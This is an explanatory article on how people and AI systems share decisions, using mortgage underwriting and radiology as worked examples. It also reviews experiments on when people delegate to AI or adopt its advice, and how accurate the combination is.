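# Human-in-the-loop AI decisions: who decides what, and why shared decisions can take longer

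## What it means for people and AI to share a decision

In human-in-the-loop decision-making, the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes effect only after a person has acted on it. The system proposes, ranks or scores, and a person approves, changes or rejects. Banks work this way with loan applications, hospitals with scans, and courts with estimates of reoffending. Organisations usually do this for safety. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats the moment before an output takes effect as the most important one for oversight, because a person can still step in before anyone comes to harm. This oversight takes attention and time. How much it takes depends on which decisions an organisation's people hand to the AI, how they settle disagreements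 with it, and how long a decision then takes from start to finish.

### One loan application, stage by stage

In an invented case, a woman applies for a mortgage. Her income is steady, but she paid three loan instalments late while she was ill last winter.

*Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on decisions in companies, divides an action like this into a trigger, a decision and an execution, with optional controls on the last two. It helps to split the decision further into analysis, recommendation and choice. A person, the AI or both together can handle any of these stages.

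| Stage | A person | The AI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A clerk opens a file when the form arrives | Software notices that a customer's fixed rate is ending and opens a file | Software flags the customer and an adviser decides whether to write to her |
| Analysis | An officer reads the payslips and the credit report | A model computes the probability of default | The model computes the probability and the officer reads the hospital letter |
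| Recommendation | A junior officer writes a memo | The system outputs "approve" or "refuse" | The officer corrects a draft by the system |
| Decision | An underwriter signs | The system approves every case above a cut-off | The system approves clear cases and passes on the rest |
| Control | An auditor rereads a sample of files | Software blocks loans above a legal limit | Software picks out odd files and an auditor reads them |
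| Execution | A member of staff releases the money | The payment system releases it | The system prepares the payment and a member of staff confirms it |

Marx and colleagues propose dividing work between people and AI according to how routine the problem is, how bad a mistake would be, how clear the goal is and how many answers are possible. Checking the paint on a car part is routine, there are only two possible answers and a mistake does little harm, so they give it to the AI. To choose the site of a new factory, they would have the AI screen locations and challenge the planners' reasoning, but they doubt it could handle the whole decision. These examples are illustrations, and the paper does not test whether firms that divide work this way make better decisions.

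The US Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the part of the housing department (HUD) that insures mortgages, uses a system like the one in the loan example. According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* page, a statistical algorithm scores the borrower's credit history and application data and returns "Accept" or "Refer" in real time. After an "Accept", the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, unless the handbook requires the lender to downgrade the result manually. After a "Refer", a human underwriter must review the case. The lender may not accept or refuse anyone on the score alone.

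This workflow illustrates most of the vocabulary for shared decisions. The FHA lender is *in the loop*, since no loan goes through until someone at the lender acts. If the software approved and paid out loans by itself while an officer monitored it and could stop it, the officer would be *on the loop*. "Refer" is a *deferral*, a rule by which the AI passes a case to a person.

*Delegation* means handing a case to the AI before seeing its answer, as when a bank lets a model decide all small personal loans. *Adoption* means seeing the AI's answer and then choosing to use it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an experiment on adoption. Participants playing loan officers rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the system's prediction of repayment, and could then revise their rating. People may well delegate and adopt on different grounds,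 because they judge the system when they delegate and a particular answer when they adopt.

An *override* is a decision against the AI's recommendation. For example, an FHA lender overrides an "Accept" by downgrading it manually. Approving a loan marked "Refer" is not an override, because "Refer" sends the application to a person for judgement without a verdict on the applicant. In guidance archived in 2012, HUD held lenders accountable for meeting its eligibility rules regardless of the algorithm's assessment.

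Some writers want people to do more than sign off on each case. For bank loans, *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) recommends "human-in-command", in which the loan officer makes the final decision on each application, decides when the bank uses the AI at all, and can suspend it if there are signs of systematic bias.

The person whose job is to make a decision may not be the one really deciding. EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for cases where an officer is formally in the loop but signs whatever the system proposes. It says people hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if the recommendation later proves right, and because they feel unqualified to contradict a system that works on specialised data. Deferral to a person can also fail, because a system may register high uncertainty about a case and still not pass it on unless its designers have built in a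 mechanism for doing so.

### Each function has its own degree of automation

A bank's lending has no single level of automation. The standard explanation comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. In the mortgage case, software might fetch the credit report with no human help, compute the default risk with almost none, only suggest a decision, and then transfer the money automatically once the underwriter has signed.

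The choice of action can be automated to different degrees, on a ten-step scale from a computer that gives no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer goes ahead, which moves her from in the loop to on the loop. If she is busy, the application waits for her at level five but goes through without her at level six.

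Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. The loan officer who no longer calculates debt ratios now has to read scores, work out why a score differs from her own impression, and record her reasons for departing from it. Settling a disagreement between a person's judgement and the AI's output is *reconciliation*, which she did not have to do when she calculated the ratios herself. How much reconciliation an organisation should require depends partly on the stakes. In a checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026) advises formal, fail-safe oversight for high-risk processing and accepts lighter arrangements where little can go wrong.

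### Bounded, formal and substantive rationality

A competent officer and an accurate model can disagree about the same loan applicant partly because neither takes everything into account. Herbert Simon, who helped to found both the study of organisational decisions and AI research, described a fully rational choice as listing all the alternatives, working out all their consequences and comparing them. *Making Choices Rational* recounts his argument that no person or organisation can do this. He used the term *bounded rationality* for how people decide instead. With limited time, attention and information, they choose something good enough, which he called satisficing. For example, an officer with twelve files to finish by five o'clock checks whether an application meets the required standard rather than searching for the best possible loan for the applicant.

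Simon hoped that computers would loosen these limits by turning messy problems into well-defined ones. Whether AI makes organisations more rational is still in dispute. A credit model can compare the applicant with far more past borrowers than an officer remembers, but it is limited too, because it can use only what somebody recorded and fed into it.

A different distinction goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. *Formal rationality* means judging a case by calculation under general rules. *Substantive rationality* means judging it by its context and the values at stake. Suppose the model estimates the woman's risk of default at 14%, based on how past loans to people with her income and payment record turned out. The bank's cut-off is 10%, so the model's output is a refusal. The officer sees that all the late payments happened during an illness that is now over. She also thinks the bank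 owes something to a customer who had paid on time for years before that. Both judgements are rational in Weber's sense, but the model's favours refusing the loan and the officer's favours granting it.

Nishant, Schneckenberg and Ravishankar (2024) argue in *The formal rationality of artificial intelligence-based algorithms and the problem of bias* that algorithms sort data mechanically, through mathematical optimisation, and that this can produce biased decisions even when the data are largely free of bias. The argument is strongest against models that receive only a row of numbers. Newer systems take in more information. *CredWise* (2026) describes a credit-risk system that retrieves the relevant lending policy, presents it alongside the prediction, an explanation and financial analytics, and leaves the final decision to a human reviewer. Such a system could presumably also read a hospital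 letter, but that would not settle whether illness should excuse a late payment.

Human underwriters also mix rule-following with judgement, because formal rules can require them to make a judgement and document it. Under the manual underwriting rules in HUD's *FHA SF Handbook Excerpts* (2015), a borrower's history is acceptable if she made every housing and instalment payment on time for twelve months and had no more than two 30-day late payments in the past twenty-four. Our applicant fails that test, so the underwriter must determine whether the late payments came from disregard for obligations, inability to manage debt or extenuating circumstances, and may approve the loan only after documenting extenuating circumstances.

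The officer may be less fair than the model. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) works through four combinations of lender and model when the model is unsure. In one, the lender grants a loan the model would have refused, using context it lacked. In another, the lender refuses an applicant whom the model rated a low risk. If such refusals correlate with race or sex, human review has made the outcome worse than the model's. The paper adds that identifying in advance which lenders will override the model well is an unsolved problem. Formal rules exist partly to restrain lenders like the second one.

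### Three sources of mismatch and their remedies

*Mismatched rationalities* is the general name for a person and a system assessing the same case with different aims, evidence or standards for what counts as a good reason. These three differences look alike from outside, because an observer sees only that an officer disagrees with a score. Each needs a different remedy, and an organisation that picks the wrong one spends time without resolving the disagreement.

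An AI system and the person using it can have different aims because the system optimises what its designers chose. The credit model predicts default, while the officer also considers the bank's aims of keeping customers, obeying fair-lending law and treating people decently. More data will not remove this difference. Someone with authority has to decide how much expected loss the bank will accept for its other aims, and then change the model's target or its cut-off.

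A gap in evidence is easier to close. The officer has read the hospital letter, which the model lacks, while the model draws on thousands of repayment histories that she has never seen. The missing information can be shared by adding the letter to the file in a form the system can use, or by showing her how borrowers with similar gaps in their records went on to pay. *CredWise* keeps its prediction, policy evidence, explanation and analytics separate so that a reviewer can inspect what an output is based on, which should also help her find out what information the system lacked.

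People can share aims and evidence and still disagree about what counts as a good reason. *Making Choices Rational* contrasts Simon with the organisation theorist James March, who distinguished a logic of consequences from a logic of appropriateness. A person following the logic of consequences compares expected outcomes, while one following the logic of appropriateness asks what someone in her role should do in that kind of situation. The officer may accept the 14%, want the bank to avoid losses, and still think it wrong to refuse this woman because other people with similar records defaulted. A better explanation of the score would not change the officer's mind. It helps to have a rule for which kind of reason prevails in which cases and who has the last word. Under HUD's handbook, for example, documented extenuating circumstances can justify approval despite a poor payment history.

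Loan experiments tend to remove much of the extra knowledge and many of the aims that a loan officer can bring to a decision. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* participants gained or lost up to ten cents a loan depending only on whether their decision matched the borrower's repayment, so they had little reason to pursue any other aim. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports a task in which the decision rested entirely on eleven listed features, so there was no other evidence, such as a hospital letter, to find. These designs are sensible for studying whether people follow advice, but less useful for studying disagreements in which the officer knows or wants something that the model does not.

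### Measures of quality

*Accuracy* is the share of decisions that turn out right, so measuring it requires knowing the right answer. This is difficult with loans because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The calibration experiment used a dataset of 255,347 loans with known outcomes, which made it possible to score refusals too.

Two further measures describe how people use the AI. *Over-reliance*, also called automation bias, is following the AI when it is wrong. *Under-reliance* is rejecting or discounting it when it is right. Suppose an officer handles 100 applications and the AI is right about 80 of them. She follows it on 70 of those 80 and on 12 of the 20 it gets wrong. Her over-reliance is 12 in 20, or 60%, and her under-reliance is 10 in 80, or 12.5%. Because the only options are approve and refuse, she decides correctly whenever she rejects a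 wrong answer, so she makes 70 + 8 = 78 correct decisions.

If she would have got 75 right by herself, the AI has helped her. The bank would still have done better with the AI alone. *Complementarity* means that person and AI together do better than either does alone, so here it needs at least 81. Compared with the AI alone, she changes the result only when she overrides it, which gives a simple sum:

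accuracy together = accuracy of the AI + (good overrides − bad overrides) ÷ number of cases

She made eight good overrides and ten bad ones, so the bank got two fewer correct decisions than if she had always followed the AI. When the AI is more accurate than the person, complementarity depends on whether good overrides outnumber bad ones. That in turn depends on *metaknowledge*, which is knowing in which cases one's own judgement is likely to be right.

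The 60% may overstate the AI's influence, because she might have made some of those twelve errors anyway. Many experiments therefore use the two-stage design found in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, in which participants decide alone before they see any advice. A change from a right answer to a wrong one is then much better evidence that the advice misled them.

### Faster cases and slower decisions

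*Time per case* is the time a person spends working on one case. The *decision cycle* is the total time from the event that calls for a decision to the action taken, including all waiting. One can get shorter while the other gets longer.

Suppose that before the AI arrived every application took an officer 60 minutes and the bank answered in two days. Now the system clears 80 applications in 100, which take ten minutes each and get an answer in one day. The other 20 go to an underwriter, who spends 90 minutes on each and has to wait for documents, so that the answer takes nine days. Average working time has fallen from 60 minutes to 26. The average cycle has risen from 2 days to 2.6. Most applicants got a faster answer, and the whole increase fell on the fifth whose cases were hard. (The figures are invented, but nothing about them is exotic.)

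Most of those nine days are spent waiting. The FHA's score is available immediately at any hour, while underwriters keep office hours and landlords may be slow to answer letters. The score can also affect how much paperwork the lender has to do. Under the handbook that HUD was replacing in 2015, unless the score was an "Accept", the lender had to document the borrower's past twelve months of housing payments from the credit report, the landlord, the mortgage servicer or cancelled cheques. Crootof and colleagues (2023), whom EDPS quotes, warn of hybrid systems in which "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed".

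That warning is easy to apply too broadly. Waiting days for a hospital letter may allow the underwriter to approve the woman who was ill. A long cycle also doesn't show that disagreement between the officer and the model caused the delay, because the letter takes just as long to arrive when they agree. To attribute the delay to disagreement, one would have to know how long the same kinds of hard cases took before the bank had a model, and how much of the added time people spent on the disagreement itself.

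## Experiments on which decisions people hand to AI

A bank with a credit model has to choose which applications the model decides by itself. Its managers can write a rule, or they can let each loan officer choose case by case. Most surveys and experiments study this case-by-case choice. Some measure which decisions people say they would hand to AI, some record which ones they do hand over, and a few calculate how much accuracy people would gain by handing over the right ones.

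### What people say they would give up

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) collected 1,000 responses through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs. Each respondent read about one of 100 tasks, such as diagnosing cancer, hiring an employee or reading a bedtime story to a child, and picked one of four arrangements: no AI (scored 1), a person leading with help from the AI (2), the AI leading with help from a person (3), or full automation (4). The most common answer was 2, and no task's average rounded up to 4.

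Only about five people rated each task in each version of the survey, so the scores for individual tasks are rough, though their order is plausible. Among a doctor's tasks, respondents gave 2.4 to diagnosing flu, 2.0 to diagnosing cancer and 1.4 to explaining a cancer diagnosis and the treatment options to the patient.

That order suggests that people hold on to high-stakes decisions, but the full set of answers only weakly supports this. For tasks that an expert would do, respondents who thought failure more likely or more harmful were slightly less willing to involve AI. The correlations were between −0.11 and −0.14, too small to be significant after Lubars and Tan corrected for making 25 comparisons. For tasks that respondents would do themselves, risk made no significant difference. One possible reason is that each person rated only one task, so no one had to compare a cancer diagnosis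 with a dinner reservation.

Trust in the machine's ability had the strongest correlation with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for experts' tasks. This is less informative than it looks, because asking people whether they trust an AI to do a task reliably is close to asking whether they would let it do the task. The features of the tasks may be more useful. Respondents were less willing to hand over work that called for social skill or creativity. Enjoyment may matter too. Reading a bedtime story scored 1.8 and scheduling an important business meeting scored 3, although respondents thought a failure in scheduling the meeting would be worse.

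*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) reports that participants in a study by He and colleagues (2023) were comfortable with full automation when mistakes would be minor and easy to fix. On more complex tasks, users preferred fuller interfaces that gave them direct access to more functions. The paper also cites work in which people wanted more help and transparency on unfamiliar tasks, and less support as they became proficient. If that holds generally, people most want help from AI on tasks where they are least able to tell whether it is right.

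Workers were somewhat more open to handing tasks to AI in a survey that asked only about tasks they were familiar with. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks between January and May 2025. One task was a credit analyst's job of judging a loan's risk from credit data and financial statements. The researchers first had workers think about job security and enjoyment, then asked them to rate on a five-point scale how much they wanted an AI to do each task completely for them. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks, but 4 or higher for only 7%. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free time for more valuable work.

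In 45% of the occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, which the researchers' scale defines as person and AI together outperforming either alone. The most popular choice therefore assumes complementarity, which is hard to achieve.

What workers want also differs from how people use AI. Shao and colleagues compared workers' ratings with usage data from the chatbot Claude.ai for December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of the chatbot's use. Some of those occupations may be small, and few people had AI agents at work at the time, but the gap is still a good reason to study what people do as well as what they say they want.

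### What people give up when they have the choice

Two well-known findings about how people respond to algorithms conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who watched an algorithm make mistakes lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made mistakes at the same task, even when the algorithm was better. They called this *algorithm aversion*. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) described *algorithm appreciation*, a preference for advice from an algorithm over advice from a person. The aversion in the 2015 study was a reaction to seeing errors. As Sele and Chugunova (2024) point out in *Putting a human in the loop*, participants in that study who had not seen the algorithm perform were either indifferent to its advice or preferred it.

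Sele and Chugunova ran an experiment with 292 people, most of them students in Zurich. Participants had to predict how US high-school students had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each student. They chose between an estimate from a statistical model and one from another person. The researchers told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and used only human estimates that were within two percentiles of the model's. Participants who had to accept the estimate unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. The share was seven percentage points higher among those who could adjust the estimate before submitting it.

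Nobody in the experiment could decline both estimates and decide unaided, so the 66% measures a preference for an algorithm over a stranger. Sele and Chugunova left out that option to keep overconfidence from affecting the result, since people generally give advice less weight than their own judgement. A loan officer deciding whether to leave a case to the model compares the model with herself, so she may be much less willing to delegate. The seven-point rise is easier to apply to workplaces, so an organisation that lets its staff change an AI's output can probably expect more of them to use it.

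*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied quiz players who could watch an AI fail before deciding whether to let it continue. In 24 matches, nine teams of experienced trivia players, 23 people in all, competed alongside 16 AI agents. On the opening question of each round, any player could interrupt with an answer, and a wrong answer shut out the whole team. A team could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. Leaving it unmuted was a form of delegation, because the agent could answer before anyone had checked. Given a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

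Across 387 delegation decisions, Gor and colleagues found that teams usually muted their AI agents too late, whereas algorithm aversion would suggest muting too soon. Judged with hindsight, 73% of mutings came after the best moment and 18% came before it, though the early ones missed it by almost ten questions in a round of twenty. Eight of the nine teams still scored more than they would have by leaving their agents on throughout, and the teams captured 79% of the largest possible gain. These are estimates, since nobody can know whether a person would have answered correctly if the AI had not answered.

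People also differ in how they treat the same advice. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* describes a study of 140 senior US executives. Each considered the same hypothetical investment in a new technology, learned that an AI system had recommended it, and stated how likely they were to invest and how much. Depending on their decision-making style, some committed up to 18% more than others. Executives with a structured, logical style were reluctant to lose autonomy, while those who tend to postpone decisions were happy to leave the choice to the AI. The article warns that people who delegate this way may be using the AI to protect themselves from blame.

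Every executive received the same recommendation, so it is unclear how much of the 18% is due to AI. Bold and cautious executives might have invested different sums without it. The task also had no correct answer, so the study cannot show who was right to follow the advice. MIT Sloan Management Review also says that AI makes decisions much faster for executives who delegate, but the questions it describes covered likelihood, money and the AI input executives preferred, and did not measure speed.

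The consequences of a mistake may matter as well as the person's style. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, a study in *Management Science*, examines how loss aversion affects people's willingness to delegate decisions. In principle, it could make them delegate more or less. A loan officer who dreads having a default on her record might pass a doubtful case to the model so that the loss is not hers, or keep the case because a loss she could have prevented would feel worse. Experiments that pay for right answers and deduct nothing for wrong ones reveal little about either motive.

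### Why it matters which cases people hand over

How often people delegate is a poor measure of whether they benefit. Suppose that of 100 cases, 50 are type A and 50 are type B. The AI is right on 90% of type A and 60% of type B, while the person is right on 70% of type A and 80% of type B.

| Who decides | Type A right | Type B right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 45 | 30 | 75 |
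| The person decides everything | 35 | 40 | 75 |
| The AI takes A, the person takes B | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| The AI takes a random half of each type | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| The AI takes B, the person takes A | 35 | 30 | 65 |

Each type A case that the person hands over adds 0.2 correct decisions on average, and each type B case that she hands over costs 0.2. With 50 cases of each type, this gives:

correct decisions = 75 + 10 × (share of A handed over − share of B handed over)

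The total amount she delegates doesn't affect how many she gets right. If she hands over 60% of type A and 40% of type B, she gets 77 right. If she hands over 90% of type A and 70% of type B, she still gets 77 right. To reach 85, she has to tell the two types apart. For that she needs metaknowledge, which here means knowing that she is weaker on type A, and some idea of how good the AI is.

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) found that people were poor at choosing which decisions to hand to AI. The detailed figures come from its working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019). Workers on Mechanical Turk sorted 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing among ten possible labels for each. Some worked alone. Others could hand a photograph to an image-recognition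 system. They knew the system's overall accuracy but did not see its answer. In a third arrangement, the AI went first and passed some photographs to people.

| Arrangement | Photographs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI alone | 77.0% |
| The AI deferring to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect allocation, with hindsight | 89.9% |

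Letting people delegate improved their results by 2.3 points, but the gain was not statistically significant, and they still did worse than the AI alone. The figure for perfect allocation shows that the people and the AI could have complemented each other well, but participants failed to identify the right photographs to hand over. They delegated more as difficulty rose among photographs that most people found easy, but delegation was unrelated to difficulty among hard photographs, which fewer than 70% of people working alone got right.

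Reluctance to use the AI could also produce this result, so a second experiment with 453 people tested for it. Participants who were given no rule for delegating handed over 13% of the photographs. Another group, taught to classify a photograph themselves if they were certain and delegate it otherwise, handed over 34%. For a third group, the software delegated every photograph about which they reported any doubt, and the rate was almost the same as in the second group. People who were averse to the AI would be unlikely to have followed the rule so closely.

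Yet accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% among those who learned the rule, which was again not a significant increase. Handing over the same number of extra photographs at random would have added about one percentage point, because the AI was more accurate on average. Fügener and colleagues conclude that participants delegated sensibly given how hard they thought each photograph was, but misjudged which ones were hard for them.

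The data suggest that people had some of this metaknowledge. When they kept a photograph instead of handing it to the AI, they were right 43% of the time at the lowest level of reported certainty and 87% of the time at the highest. But they could not rank the hard photographs well, and their average certainty on these barely changed with difficulty. Overlap between human and AI errors also limited the gain from delegation. The figures in the table imply that the AI was right on about 64% of the photographs that people working alone got wrong, compared with 77% overall. So even people who knew exactly where they were weak would have handed the AI a harder than average set.

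### When the AI decides what to pass on

The deferral rule that reached 87% used the AI's score for each label, an estimate of the chance that the label was right. If the best score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, a person's answer counted instead. A designer sets a rule like this in advance, as happens in some systems for reading medical scans. The rule worked because the scores were reliable. They averaged 0.769 across the 100 photographs, and the AI got 77 right.

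Pairing the AI with even low-performing people helped. Of 146 pairings of the AI with a participant, only three did worse than the AI alone. In a later test with blurred photographs, the AI's accuracy fell to 54%, and deferral still raised accuracy by nine points.

The researchers calculated the 87% rather than observing it in a working team. Everyone in that group labelled all 100 photographs, and the researchers worked out afterwards which answers the AI would have used. In practice, people would see only the cases that were difficult for the AI, and they might tire of them or lose confidence. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, offers some reassurance. It reports that Hemmer and colleagues found better performance and higher satisfaction when an AI delegated to people, whether or not those people knew it was doing so.

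Unreliable confidence scores are a more serious problem. The quiz agents, which ran on language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave each answer a confidence score. Gor and colleagues found that when the agents and the human players disagreed, picking the answer with the higher model confidence was right about half the time. A deferral rule based on those scores would have handed off many of the wrong questions.

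### Seeing the answer before deciding

Deciding whether to adopt an AI's answer is different from deciding whether to delegate, because a person can sometimes recognise a right answer that she could not have produced. In the bonus questions of the quiz, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI agents before settling on a final answer. Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time, and the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. This is a clear case of complementarity, because the final answers were right more often than the 77.6% that a team would have scored by always picking the better of its two agents with hindsight.

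The teams missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and they switched to a wrong answer in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. But when one agent repeated the team's mistake and the other was right, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. A second opinion from an AI can therefore make an error harder to correct if it agrees with the error. In the conference proceedings version, Gor and colleagues give slightly lower values for the three figures: 3.7%, 1.5% and 60.7%.

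Teams also got better at choosing between the two agents. When the agents disagreed, the share of cases in which the team picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. However, the questions favoured collaboration, because their writers deliberately combined things that people find hard, such as precise factual recall, with things that AI finds hard, such as indirect cultural references. Few organisations have caseloads designed so that people and AI can cover for each other.

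In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants who could adjust a recommendation did so 63% of the time, and their changes made the predictions slightly worse. Their final predictions missed by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for people who had to accept the recommendation. They adjusted 60% of the recommendations that were furthest from the truth and 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to the worst ones.

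This result is discouraging if the human's purpose is to catch large errors, but it doesn't show that the participants were careless. The model's recommendations were badly wrong when a student did much better or worse than the nine facts it used suggested. The participants had the same nine facts and no feedback, so they couldn't have identified these cases from what was on the screen.

The quiz teams look like an exception in the wider literature. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Afroogh and colleagues summarise the loss as 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.27 for tasks that involved making a decision. The combination gained 0.46 when people were better than the AI to begin with and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. The quiz and the photograph experiment both show that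 a combination can gain even when the AI is better than the people, but they relied on conditions that a typical workplace may lack. The quiz used questions written so that people and AI would complement each other, and the photograph experiment used well-calibrated scores.

### How far this applies to professional work

The rates at which participants delegated in these experiments are poor guides to what a doctor or an underwriter would do, because no participant risked harming a patient, damaging a career or being sued. The people who sorted photographs earned about $4.45 for roughly an hour's work, with five cents depending on each answer. The students in Zurich could earn at most 15 Swiss francs for accuracy, based on one prediction chosen at random. The quiz players cared about winning, but their prizes were online gift cards worth $600 in total. Responsibility might make a professional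 want to keep decisions, or make her glad to hand them over, as some of the executives were.

People probably have trouble knowing their own weak spots in other tasks too. Fügener and colleagues chose a task that needs no training so that the result would apply widely, and they cite research in which training barely improved metaknowledge and experts sometimes had less of it than beginners. The quiz results also suggest this, since strong teams were especially prone to stick with a wrong answer once an agent had confirmed it, and a team's skill at trivia did not predict its skill at using AI.

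It is less clear that feedback would help. In another of the photograph experiments, participants saw the correct answer after every choice but delegated no better. That result is hard to interpret because accuracy in that round was unusually low in both groups. The quiz teams did improve over a few hours of play, but they learned the right answer within minutes, whereas a lender waits years to see whether a borrower repays.

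Online tasks probably understate the value of human overrides, because the participants in Zurich had no information that the model lacked, whereas a loan officer may have a hospital letter that wasn't in the model's data.

The systems in these experiments are also old. The image classifier dates from 2016, and newer language models outperform the ones behind the quiz agents. In the worked example, if a better model raised accuracy on type B from 60% to 85%, it would be more accurate than the person on both types. She would then do best by handing over all 100 cases, getting 87.5 right on average. She could improve on that only by spotting the AI's individual mistakes or by using information it lacked.

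A person who delegates a photograph gives up one small decision, but professional work is also moving towards longer tasks, such as those that software developers give to coding agents. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) argues that when an AI works through many steps on its own, users have fewer chances to intervene, and more depends on how they specify the task at the start and check the result at the end. Someone who misjudges what to hand over in such a task may not find out until the work is finished.

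## Radiologists reading scans with AI: an experiment and a screening trial

Radiology is a stronger test of shared decisions than quizzes or photograph sorting, because radiologists have years of training and often know things about a patient that the AI does not, such as a persistent cough. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 count of 119 AI products for reading scans, made by 55 companies, most of them meant to support a radiologist rather than work alone. The paper's experiment tested whether that support makes radiologists more accurate, and whether dividing the scans between radiologists and the AI would work better.

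### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and 33 were staff of a hospital group in Vietnam. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several conditions, using only the image.

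Each radiologist worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each condition, the radiologist used a slider to rate how likely the patient was to have it, and said whether to treat or follow up. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

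A group of 159 radiologists saw each patient only once. The 33 in Vietnam read the same 60 patients with each of the four sets of information, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the AI's earlier output. Another 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings made it possible to see how a radiologist's judgment of the same scan changed.

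Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers had five experienced chest specialists judge every case and counted a condition as present if the average probability they gave was above one half. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the panel, and a disease that all five specialists overlooked would count as absent. The main results held when the researchers determined the correct answers in other ways, including one that used only cases where the panel's judgment was clear.

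The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient with the condition 85% of the time. A statistical formula that optimally combined a radiologist's judgement with the AI's probability would have done so 88% of the time, so the two could have complemented each other.

Seeing the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they hadn't ignored it. The clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%. Radiologists spent about 2.8 minutes on each patient, and the AI slowed them by 4%, or roughly seven seconds. The delay matters little for one scan, but the system would have slowed down a hospital that bought it to save time.

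The average did not change because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent or when the radiologist had been unsure. It hurt performance when it gave a mid-range probability or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong. With the AI, 48% of the radiologists did better.

Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Some participants could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but they did not respond to the AI differently from those who couldn't. The group was also about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the scans for real patients.

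### How to combine two opinions about one scan

Extra information should not make a radiologist's decisions worse on average, since she could always ignore it. The standard for using it well is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. If she thinks a patient has a 60% chance of disease, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. To take account of new evidence, she multiplies those odds by a number that measures how strongly the evidence favours disease, which is below 1 if the evidence points against it.

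Suppose that 10% of patients have the disease, and that the AI gives this patient a probability of 30%. Taken alone, the AI's output is evidence for disease because it is well above 10%, even though it is lower than the radiologist's 60%. It raises the odds from 10:90 to 30:70, a factor of about 3.9. If she treats it as independent of her own reading, she multiplies her odds of 1.5 (60:40) by 3.9 and gets 5.8, a probability of 85%.

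This is a mistake, because she and the AI are looking at the same scan. When a scan looks suspicious enough for her to say 60%, the AI usually gives it a high score too, so a score of only 30% suggests that what she noticed may be harmless. Suppose that, among the patients she rates at 60%, the AI gives this score to sick ones half as often as to healthy ones. The right multiplier is then 0.5, which lowers her odds from 1.5 to 0.75, a probability of 43%, whereas ignoring the overlap would have raised her estimate.

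Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the two opinions with this equation:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's multiplier) + d × log(own odds)

For a perfect Bayesian reader, b and d are both 1, and the multiplier allows for the overlap. The version that best described the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, with a multiplier that ignored the overlap. They gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight Bayes' rule would give it, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated it as if it came from a different scan. In the example, this version gives odds of about 2.0, so the radiologist ends at 67% instead of the correct 43%.

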